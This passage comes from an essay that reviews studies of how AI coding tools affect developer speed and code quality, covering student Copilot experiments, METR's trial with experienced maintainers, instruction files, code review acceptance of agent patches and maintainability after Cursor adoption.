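Both explanations fit the two results, and so would many mixtures of them. Freelancers can't work on Google's internal systems, but Google's engineers could have written the toy web server with and without their usual AI features. A saving near 56% would have pointed to the task as the reason the results differ, and one near 21% to the people or the tools. If times varied about as much as they did on the logging task, these outcomes would be about four standard errors apart in a trial of the same size, which is enough to distinguish them.

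### Students working in unfamiliar code

If existing code alone removed most of AI's benefit, students adding features to someone else's program should gain little from AI. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness, Efficiency*, Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) asked ten undergraduates to extend a 3,818-line web application that they had not worked on before. Each student added one feature without Copilot and then a similar one with it. One feature let users enter a distance in miles or kilometres, and the other let them choose a profile picture. Both required students to add controls to a form, make them work, and save the data. Students had up to 30 minutes for each feature.

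Adding the controls was the only part that everyone finished, so the timing result covers only that part. Students took an average of 1,286 seconds without Copilot and 837 seconds with it, 35% less time (p = 0.04). Across the whole feature, they passed an average of 4.2 of the 13 tests without Copilot and 6.3 with it.

The session without Copilot always came first, because the researchers wanted to see how students worked before AI could influence them. By the time students switched Copilot on, they had already spent up to half an hour building a similar feature in the same application. The researchers varied which feature students built first, which evens out any difference in difficulty between the features but doesn't remove the effect of practice, as Shihab and colleagues acknowledge.

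Practice could account for much of the saving. If practice alone would have made the second attempt 20% shorter, students would have needed about 1,029 seconds without Copilot, and Copilot would have reduced that time by 19%. If practice alone would have made it 35% shorter, Copilot saved no time. The researchers could have measured the effect of practice by having some students build both features without Copilot.

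The task was also easier than much work on existing code. The instructions named the files to edit, so students didn't have to find out where a change belonged. Adding controls to a form probably also requires less knowledge of the existing program than saving new data alongside the old. Copilot mainly changed how students produced code. Writing code fell from 30% to 20% of their time and looking at web pages from 14% to 2%, while writing prompts and reading Copilot's answers took up 27%. Looking at code in the editor fell only from 27% to 22%, which could easily be due to chance.

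Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 15 graduate students, using the same application and fixed order. This time the first part took 51% less time with Copilot (632 seconds, compared with 1,282 without it). The times without Copilot were almost identical in the two experiments, so the larger saving came from faster work with it. Two-thirds of the graduate students already used AI at least weekly, whereas the undergraduates had little or no experience with AI coding assistants. That may explain the difference, although samples this small can easily differ by as much through chance.

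The graduate students also took a test of how well they understood the application after each feature. They had to say, for example, which files a programmer would change to add a new error message, and how the application would behave without a particular block of code. Students averaged 7.9 points out of 15 after working without Copilot and 7.3 after working with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). They all used Copilot for the second feature, which may exaggerate the time it saved. But this order also makes it more notable that scores didn't improve, because they should have risen if students were learning about the application as they worked. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 points for comprehension, after mostly copying and pasting Copilot's first solution.

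An experiment that ends after one change can't measure how much poor understanding slows later work. Developers who maintain a program for years return to the same code many times, and they may eventually have to do the reading that AI let them skip. If so, AI would save less time over a series of changes than it did on the first.

### A larger unfamiliar codebase

Anderson, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, used a codebase about nine times as large, with 35,000 lines in 227 files, modelled on a real business system. Ten advanced students, with an average of two and a half years of industry experience, had to fix how new users registered, which required changes to five files. In sessions held between February and May 2025, five of the students could use ChatGPT and the web, and the other five could use only the web. Each student worked under only one condition, so practice couldn't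 favour the ChatGPT group.

Three of the five students with ChatGPT completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it about a quarter of the time, so Anderson and colleagues don't attribute the higher success rate to AI with any confidence.

The students' times don't give a usable estimate of how ChatGPT changed completion time, because most of the ten students never finished the task. The result also depends on which students are counted. The three who finished with ChatGPT took 87 minutes on average, three times the 29 minutes taken by the only student who finished without it. When students who gave up or ran out of time are included, both groups averaged about 100 minutes.

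In the recordings, both groups spent about two-thirds of their time trying to understand the task and the code, and about a quarter making changes. Even cutting the time spent on changes by 60% would shorten the whole task by only 15%. To save more than that in a large unfamiliar codebase, a tool has to help people understand the code.

ChatGPT sometimes helped students and sometimes got in their way. It correctly traced one student's error to adding a user who was already in the database, though the student at first refused to believe it. Another student lost about an hour after ChatGPT misidentified the role of a piece of code. A third nearly changed the wrong part of the program because the prompt had left out the relevant code. Students had to choose what code to show ChatGPT, which is hard for someone who doesn't yet know the codebase. A coding agent can search the files itself, so such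 omissions may be less common with newer tools.

AI can also save developers more time when the code is unfamiliar, because they have more to look up than the program's maintainers do. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on whether AI assistance affects how easily other developers can later change the code, many participants struggled with unfamiliar technology and with setting up their computers for the task. AI made it easier for them to get started.

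Setting a task in existing code does not necessarily remove the speedup from AI. The evidence is modest, because the student experiments were small and Google's interval includes a slight slowdown. Still, the central estimates for the Google task and for the students using Copilot all favour AI. Becker and colleagues also allow that AI could substantially speed up work in unfamiliar codebases. If the codebase helps explain why their developers were slower with AI, it is probably because of its size and unwritten standards, or because the developers already knew it well.

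## Familiarity, size and unwritten knowledge in mature codebases

The developers in METR's trial worked on projects they already knew. On average, they had spent five years on their project, 59% of its lifetime, and contributed 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes). The projects averaged ten years of age, 1.1 million lines of code and 710 contributors. Becker and colleagues paid the 16 developers $150 an hour and asked them to split their issues (bugs to fix, features to add and other improvements) into tasks of two hours or less where they could.

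Developers first forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it. A coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet models. They did most of the work in February and March 2025. They recorded their screens and reported their active working time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

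Developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut in time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The 19% comes from a regression on the logarithms of the times:

log *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × log *F* + *ε*

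*T* is the time an issue took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is the variation that the forecast doesn't explain. The proportional change in completion time is *e*^*β* − 1. Reading this as a change in average time assumes that the unexplained variation is similar with and without AI.

The result doesn't depend much on how time was measured. On the issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' own reports. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. But the interval comes close to zero, so the trial is stronger evidence against the large saving everyone expected than for a slowdown of any particular size.

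Becker and colleagues don't claim that their developers or projects represent most software work. They think AI could speed up work on small greenfield projects and in unfamiliar codebases. They also think better models, or better ways of using early-2025 models, could speed up even the developers they studied.

### How an optional tool can cost time

The researchers examined 20 possible explanations and found some evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

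A simple model shows how these could combine. Suppose a developer needs *w* minutes to make a change by hand. Trying the AI first takes *c* minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, and yields a usable change with probability *p*. When it fails, the developer makes the change by hand after all. The average time with AI is then *c* + (1 − *p*)*w*, and the change in completion time is

*c*/*w* − *p*

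Familiarity with the code reduces *w*. A large codebase can raise *c* because a change can break more things. Missing knowledge lowers *p*. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | By hand (*w*) | AI attempt (*c*) | Chance of success (*p*) | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 min | 15 min | 50% | −25% |
| Developer knows the code | 40 min | 15 min | 50% | −13% |
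| Output takes longer to check | 60 min | 20 min | 50% | −17% |
| AI lacks project knowledge | 60 min | 15 min | 40% | −15% |
| All three | 40 min | 20 min | 40% | +10% |

AI still saves time when only one of these obstacles is present, but all three together make work slower than it would be without AI. Mature projects run by their long-standing maintainers tend to have all three, so it is hard to single out one cause of the slowdown.

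The trial's data are loosely consistent with this. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and all reported having to modify AI-generated code. In the recordings of AI-allowed work, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then discarded everything and did it by hand.

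The three obstacles can explain why the benefit disappeared, but they can't explain the slowdown on their own. Developers who judged correctly when to use AI would never have lost time by having the option, so they must sometimes have used it when it slowed them down. Their optimism could explain that. They did have some sense of where AI would help, since there was no slowdown on issues where they forecast a time saving of at least a third. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be worth some extra minutes, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Others said that taking part in the study had led them to overuse AI.

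One participant, the only active maintainer of a browser engine written in JavaScript, later published an account of the work. Two of the AI-allowed tasks were forecast to take 30 minutes and an hour, but each took more than four hours. Forecasts for other tasks were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The agent wrote tests that didn't follow the project's style, took too long to find relevant files and couldn't coordinate changes across repositories. The maintainer found some of the repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, but not faster, and doubted that lack of practice with the tools explained the slowdown.

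### Developers who already know the answer

A maintainer who already knows where a bug is and how to fix it gains little from a tool that can search for the bug and a fix. One of the developers said of specialised code they maintained that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." Several found that AI helped when the work was unfamiliar. One estimated that their first attempt at using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a commit, would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor that the project already had a helper function for testing a certain kind of change.

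To test this explanation, Becker and colleagues had developers rate their experience with each type of task from 1 ("never done this") to 5 ("I am an expert"). The slowdown was larger on issues rated 4 or 5. The researchers call this moderate evidence but warn that they had too little data to compare subgroups reliably.

The ratings cover only the later half of the issues. If those issues split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and times varied as much as in the whole trial, only a very large difference in AI's effect between the two groups would be statistically significant. For example, AI would have to leave completion times unchanged in one group and lengthen them by about 55% in the other.

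A second rating, of how much documentation developers needed, is harder to interpret because the paper describes it inconsistently. Developers scored their need from 1 (extensive) to 3 (none), but the paper says it counted scores of 1 and 2 as low need. It reports a larger slowdown where need was low. If only the description is wrong, this result supports the familiarity explanation. If the analysis grouped the scores as described, the slowdown was larger where developers needed more documentation, which counts against that explanation.

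Both ratings concern the type of task, but the explanation for the trial's overall result concerns knowledge of the codebase. All the developers knew their codebases well, so the trial doesn't compare them with people who didn't. Becker and colleagues extend the pattern by analogy and present this as a hypothesis.

Better agents should shift this balance, because a maintainer's head start matters less when an AI attempt is quick to check and usually right. It is unclear how far the balance has shifted, because most studies of newer agents score the agent's work and don't time an expert doing the same job without AI. METR's data from late 2025 are relevant to the overall effect but don't isolate the effect of familiarity.

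### Size and interdependence

The trial's evidence on size is mainly developers' comments. One said that a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, was too big for the AI, which introduced as many errors as it fixed. Another said the AI began editing unrelated parts of a file because the file was so long. Earlier experiments used smaller programs, but they also used different people, tools and tasks, so comparing the trial with them provides only weak evidence about size.

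"Size" can mean the amount of code around a change or the amount that has to change. Newer agents cope much better with the first. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if a known security flaw in a third-party component actually affects the project that uses it. In the largest projects, of up to 1.9 million lines, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 still scored about 85 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83 in the smallest projects to 71 in the largest. The agents were less consistent at giving the right reason for a verdict, especially in large projects, and developers need that reason to check a change. The task also involves analysing code without extending it, but the results suggest that the number of lines is no longer the main obstacle for strong agents.

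Agents still struggle with large changes. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) tested agents on translating whole programs into another programming language. On large programs, they repeatedly stopped with much of the work undone. For one task manager, they typically implemented 10 to 12 of more than 52 commands. Issues in the METR trial took about two hours on average, so this weakness probably mattered less there than it would in a major rewrite.

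Connections between parts of a system can cause trouble even when the system is small. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), agents became less accurate as questions moved from code within one file to behaviour that depended on the whole repository, and some of the repositories had fewer than 4,000 lines. *CrossSWE* (2026) gave agents jobs that required matching changes in several repositories, work that the browser-engine maintainer had found agents couldn't do in early 2025. Incompatible changes were the most common reason for failure, accounting for 44% of failed attempts by a GPT model, 41% by a Claude model and 29% by a DeepSeek model. These percentages don't show how often the agents failed.

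Better agents have therefore weakened the part of this mechanism that involves finding files. A developer in 2026 is less likely to wait half an hour while an agent looks for a file, but still has to check whether a change fits the code that depends on it.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Developers in the trial often said the AI lacked their undocumented knowledge of the codebase. One said it often acted like a new contributor, and that "AI doesn't pick the right location to make the edits." Another described a line of code that had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility" (newer code continuing to work with older software or data). The model lacked the developers' knowledge of what data the code would have to handle.

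The developer in such a case has the knowledge whether or not AI is allowed. A developer writing the code can apply it without extra work, but one using AI must either put it into the prompt or notice that it is missing from the result. The developer who described the backwards-compatibility case said that this kind of context was very hard to give to the model. Some of it consists of standards that reviewers enforce but have not written down. Becker and colleagues have only the developers' own reports that this slowed them, and did not measure how much unwritten knowledge each issue required.

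In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to. The developers resolved about half of the issues, and those who worked through an issue in steps did better than those who handed the agent the whole issue. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study's main barrier as the agent's lack of project-specific or tacit knowledge, and adds that the agent succeeded more often when given that knowledge. *Sharp Tools* had no comparison group working by hand, so we can't tell from it whether the agent saved time.

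Agents from 2026 still fail for this reason. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a task that depended on a contract between components (an agreement about how each will behave). The contract appeared in neither the requirement nor the source code of the component involved, and the agent submitted well-structured code that failed every test. *PRAXIS* argues that such knowledge is especially hard to retrieve because the agent sees no sign that anything is missing, so it has no reason to search.

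A newcomer to a codebase can ask a colleague about things that aren't written down. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a developer says that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth, and that "the model has no way to ask." Some teams now configure their agents to pause when they lack information, so that a developer can find the person who has it. This may prevent a wrong change, but it takes some of the developer's time.

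Code reviews let researchers observe missing knowledge on a large scale. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named an existing function, file or other item outside the proposed change. On one pull request that documented how to evaluate data, for instance, the reviewer recommended a different function that already existed elsewhere in the project. Farrag's automatic method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher.

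The odds of such a comment rose by a factor of 1.35 (interval 1.15 to 1.59) for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, which is equivalent to a rise from 6.5% to about 8.6%. Most of the increase seems to occur between small and mid-sized repositories, with little clear evidence of a further rise above about 3,000 code files.

Human-written pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar pattern, so people also need pointers to existing code. But the comparison is imprecise because many agent pull requests come from the accounts of developers who know the project and may have corrected the agent's work before submitting it.

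*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that the variance between repositories in how long pull requests took to resolve was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's. Farrag notes that differences between repositories remain large after allowing for the size and age of the codebase. Unwritten knowledge could be part of the reason, but so could a project's tests or how promptly its maintainers respond.

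### Following the code that is already there

An agent can learn some of a project's unwritten conventions, such as how it names fields, by reading the code. The browser-engine maintainer was surprised that Cursor's agent failed to do so, despite many examples in neighbouring folders.

Agents have become much better at inferring a project's unwritten conventions from its code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small task-management program and had four agents, running Claude and GPT models from 2026, add a feature to it. The agents had to choose between two equally correct ways of writing the code, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With no examples to follow, they made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 runs. The researchers had told the agents to follow the project's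 conventions, but not what those conventions were.

The location of the examples strongly affected whether agents followed them. The program had one set of files for tasks and a parallel set for projects, and the new feature concerned tasks. Agents adopted the less natural style in 347 of 360 runs when only the three task files used it, and in 13 of 360 when only the three project files did. For one agent, moving two examples to different task files raised adoption from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15.

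Following the nearest code is usually sensible, but in an old project that code may be what the maintainers want to replace. For example, the maintainers may know that the team chose a new style last year and hasn't yet converted the old files. An agent that copies the surrounding code will reproduce the old style, and the developer has to notice and correct it. Better agents have reduced the problem where nearby code follows a convention consistently, but not where the code is inconsistent or the reason behind it matters.

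### Whether instruction files supply the missing context

Developers can record project knowledge for agents, such as how to run the tests or which conventions to follow, in a file like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) found configuration for AI coding tools, mostly such files, in 2,853 of 32,564 established open-source projects, about 9%. By comparison, Robbes and colleagues estimate that 22% to 29% of a broader sample of 128,018 projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. The samples differ, but agents probably often work without any written guidance from the project.

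Tests of these files seem to contradict one another. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. With the files, the agents' success rate was 2.4% higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). When the agents generated their own files, success fell by about 2%, which could also be due to chance, and costs rose by more than 20%.

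*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions: no context file, the full file, and a set of reference pages the agent could consult. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 53% of attempts without a file and 56% in each of the other conditions. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, succeeded in 59% without a file, 57% with the full file and 53% with the reference pages. With 15 to 17 tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

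Yet Zhu and colleagues found that adding a one-line rule to the instruction file had a very large effect. They had agents add a feature to four open-source projects in a format that contradicted the existing code. Agents wrote working code in the required format in 117 of 120 runs with the rule, but never used that format in 120 runs without it.

Gloaguen and colleagues, like Khatri, counted a task as a success when hidden tests passed, and tests usually accept any code that works. Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the agent had followed the convention. An instruction file can therefore make agents follow a project's conventions without making them better at solving its problems. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents followed instructions well, and they recommend using the files for non-standard practices but not for general descriptions of the project.

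Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI rewrite each one as a detailed specification, using the finished solution as a guide. This makes the test of coding ability fairer, but the specifications may supply some of the knowledge an agent would otherwise have lacked, which would also leave the files less to add.

Khatri examined some attempts that nearly succeeded and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge. One agent renewed an expired login only after a request had failed, but the project wanted it renewed in advance. Khatri classes this as a poor design choice. A maintainer might instead call it an unwritten expectation that one sentence could have conveyed, so it is hard to tell after the fact whether an agent lacked skill or knowledge.

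Instruction files may save time even when they don't raise success rates. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, the kind of fact a maintainer knows but may never think to mention. With that warning, Claude ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though this result comes from only five tasks and could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

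Somebody has to write such a file and keep it accurate. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that an outdated fact can be worse than a missing one, because an agent will act on it as though it were current. The people writing the file also can't include what they don't realise they know. Maintainers may discover a rule only when an agent breaks it. That first failure wastes time, but adding the rule to the file may prevent repeats. Developers would see more of these first failures in an experiment that starts with a newly written file than in a project that has used agents for a year.

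### AI work among old systems at a bank

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better outcome in a setting full of unwritten knowledge. In August and September 2025, one engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco used four AI agents to build a digital-signature service. The bank had planned the work for four people over about 18 weeks. The engineer finished in nine weeks and accepted 90% of the AI-generated code at first review without changing its structure.

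The paper compares the results with a plan and the team's earlier projects, not with a control group, and the engineer who did the work also collected the data. It reports that effort per unit of complexity fell by 51%, from 8.93 hours to 2.2, but that would be a fall of 75%. It attributes much of the shorter schedule to fewer meetings and handovers between specialists. The METR trial couldn't have measured time saved in that way, because it timed individual developers on individual issues.

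Much of the code was new, although Vilas Boas and colleagues describe the project as brownfield. The engineer spent most of the first three weeks creating repositories and infrastructure, and the service went live only in October. The old systems mattered mainly because the new service had to connect to them. The specifications given to the agents most often omitted undocumented contracts with those systems. When a specification left one out, the agents wrote code that violated it, and repairing the code took more effort than writing a fuller specification would have.

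The engineer had worked with the bank's technology and business for four years, and Vilas Boas and colleagues consider this knowledge essential for directing the agents and judging their output. Familiarity makes a developer faster by hand, which leaves AI less time to save, but it also helps the developer tell an agent what it needs to know and spot mistakes quickly. It may therefore reduce AI's benefit on two-hour fixes to code the developer knows thoroughly, but increase it on weeks of mostly new code among familiar systems.

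## Passing tests, being accepted and staying maintainable

The web server and Google trials stopped timing when the tests passed, but a mature project rarely merges code just because it works. The contributor may also have to document it, add tests and follow the project's style, and somebody has to maintain the code afterwards. Many of these requirements are implicit standards, which reviewers enforce even though they don't appear in any test or task description. Timing that ends when the tests pass leaves out the time needed to meet them.

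The table follows one change through four stages. The times are invented, and they include the reviewer's work as well as the author's.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI | Change in completion time up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code until the tests pass | 60 min | 30 min | −50% |
| Further tests, documentation and style | 20 min | 20 min | −38% |
| Review and requested changes | 20 min | 30 min | −20% |
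| Repairs over the next year | 20 min | 30 min | −8% |

AI speeds up only the first stage, which is half of the work, so the saving would fall to 25% even if everything else took as long as before. The extra 20 minutes of review and repair reduce it further, to 8%.

More generally, suppose that each hour of work before the tests pass leads to *r* hours of work afterwards. If AI changes the time for the first part by *S* and for the later part by *L*, then

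change in completion time = (*S* + *r* × *L*) ÷ (1 + *r*)

In the example, *S* is −50%, *r* is 1 and *L* is +33%. The saving would vanish if the later work took 50% longer. But AI can also shorten the later work, for instance by drafting the documentation. If it cut that work by 60%, the total saving would be 55%, compared with 50% for the test stage alone. Measuring time only until the tests pass can therefore overstate or understate the total saving, depending on *L*.

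Someone other than the author often does the later work. The METR trial counted the time developers spent on requested changes but not their reviewers' time, so even its broader measure left out part of the work.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent worked alone and couldn't see the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. Its code passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

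The researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues by hand, and judged that none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed them (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few new tests | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 | 7 |

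Apart from the core functionality, the four attempts that passed had about as many problems as those that failed, though four is a very small sample. One of the four, a function for cutting up text so that an emoji counts as a single character, passed all 26 tests. But the agent ignored the project's existing function for counting such characters, added unnecessary checks, and didn't write adequate tests or documentation.

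METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 patches mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. The 42 minutes is 46% less than the 78 minutes that maintainers had taken from scratch. This seems to conflict with a trial in which developers were slower with AI. One likely reason is that the researchers based their estimates on a comparison of each patch with the maintainer's finished solution. A developer has no such solution and must spend time writing prompts, waiting for the agent and finding out what is wrong with its patch. METR calls the estimates very rough, and they probably understate the total time needed to use the agent's work.

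The second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used collection of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects, in which an automatic grader runs tests on an AI model's patch. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of these issues. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches, and 265 of the patches had passed the grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and were not told which patches were human-written.

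The reviewers would have merged only 68% of the human patches. METR's figures imply that they would have merged a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the grader. Dividing that by the human rate, to allow for inconsistent reviewing, gives about 55%. METR therefore concludes that roughly half of the passing AI patches would not be merged.

That adjustment relies on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate for AI patches between 46% and 68%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The human result also shows that a maintainer's decision to merge is a noisy measure of whether a patch is complete. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details that reviewers disagree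 about.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, such as verbose code or a breach of the project's standards. Others broke other code or didn't properly solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. Reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed maintainer review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

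Some conditions favoured the agents. The maintainers ignored missing tests, the most common fault in the passing patches of 2025, and the human solutions to these issues changed only about 17 lines on average. But the agents were also at a disadvantage, because each had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce acceptable patches.

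Acceptance rates in ordinary use can be much higher. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 567 pull requests written with the coding agent Claude Code, in which projects merged 83.8% of them. Developers choose which of an agent's patches to submit, and can correct them before and after review. Both rates could be right, because METR's describes first drafts and the 83.8% describes finished contributions. Neither includes the time people spent between the draft and the merge, which is needed to estimate productivity.

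Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. Timing the work until such tests pass would overstate how long a working solution took. Such rejections seem to have been uncommon in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch.

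Evidence on newer agents is less direct. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged into the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, the work one contributor merged would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, so review probably doesn't prevent large gains everywhere. But these estimates came from AI models, not timed developers, and some of the work merged on a given day may have begun earlier. The contributors were also building a coding agent, so they probably know better than most developers how to use one.

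### The next developer

AI-assisted code that has been accepted could still be harder to change later. *Echoes of AI* tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, between October 2024 and January 2025. In the first phase, volunteers added a feature to RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines. They submitted 39 valid solutions written with AI and 37 written without it. In the second phase, 75 other developers each extended one of these solutions without using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 40 of these developers to AI-assisted code and 35 to code written without AI.

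Those who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The first group therefore took 21% less time, but the interval runs from roughly 52% less to 22% more. The finished programs scored almost the same on an automatic measure of how easy code is to understand (8.49 and 8.44 out of 10), and the tests covered a median of 70% of the code in both groups. The best estimate of *L* in the formula is zero or slightly below for this kind of follow-up work, with a wide margin of error.

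In the first phase, the median time was 31% shorter with AI. That comparison wasn't randomized, since the people who used AI were those who preferred working with it. Still, the second phase showed no sign that saving this time made the next developer slower.

The experiment could have missed a moderate loss of maintainability. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants took breaks, so most of their times are estimates from memory. The instructions were also deliberately vague about the standard of quality. One participant spent 13 hours on the second task, partly on improving code as a hired consultant might, while another guessed that the actual changes had taken less than five minutes. When people decide for themselves when they are finished, differences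 in thoroughness can easily hide a difference in the code.

*Echoes of AI* also raises doubts about the size of its test system, RecipeFinder. The researchers made it as large as they thought participants could learn in the time available, but they say architectural problems need larger systems. They think AI could help more in a vast codebase, because there is more to search, or less, because it sees only part of the code at once. A small application also has few places where a poor design decision can cause trouble later, so the null result is weak evidence about projects like those in the METR trial.

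Code can also be a burden because there is so much of it, even when each file is clear. The median AI-assisted solution added fewer lines than the median handwritten one (123 compared with 166), but the average was higher (643 compared with 216) because a few AI users generated very large amounts of code. One submission added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library, and still earned one of the best quality scores.

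No participant in the first phase handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, and participants in the second phase could not use AI. Handing whole tasks to agents and using AI to work on existing code are both now common. Agents might leave more code that no person has read, but the next developer might have an agent to explain it.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Studying whole projects can reveal problems that build up over months. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, the editor that most METR participants used, and kept the 806 with at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like. Most had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones without the file and compared how the two groups changed over time. This method, called difference-in-differences,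 assumes that the adopters would have changed in the same way as the matched projects if they hadn't adopted Cursor. The two groups had changed in similar ways before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Could easily be due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +29% | No |
| Commits per month | +3% | Yes |
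| Warnings from automatic code analysis | +30% | No |
| Complexity of the code | +42% | No |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | Yes |

In the first month with Cursor, lines added rose three- to fivefold. That gain was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. Someone who measured these projects only in the first weeks would have recorded the extra output but missed most of the harm to the code.

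Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from having more code rather than worse code. Both are totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as it grows. When He and colleagues adjusted for project size, adopting Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. They think AI-written code is inherently more complex, though they acknowledge that a measure designed for human readers may not suit code that agents will maintain.

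The researchers also estimate that a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added in the following month by about 22%, other things being equal. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain from Cursor entirely, so they doubt that it explains why the gain disappeared so fast. They find it highly plausible that many developers tried the tool, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, but people edit configuration files when they are actively working on a project, so those may simply have been busy months.

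Timing could also explain part of the early surge. A team about to build something large has a good reason to set up a new tool that week, and would have written more code that month anyway. The tests on earlier months can't rule this out, because the plan to build may have prompted the team to adopt the tool.

These projects also had far fewer contributors than those in the METR trial, with a median of three among the projects that adopted Cursor. Companies with compulsory reviews might catch more problems before merging, and their staff can't stop using a required tool as easily. Cursor has also changed a great deal since the study. The study is good evidence that the rate of output in the first month poorly predicts the rate in the sixth. Its results can't be converted into a change in completion time, because it didn't measure hours worked or the value of the added lines.

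### How long agents' code survives

If agents' code needed more repair than people's, developers should change it sooner. Studies of how long agents' and people's lines stay unmodified after merging conflict. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, describe one study in which human lines lasted longer than every agent's, one that found little difference overall, and one in which code from some agents changed less often than human code.

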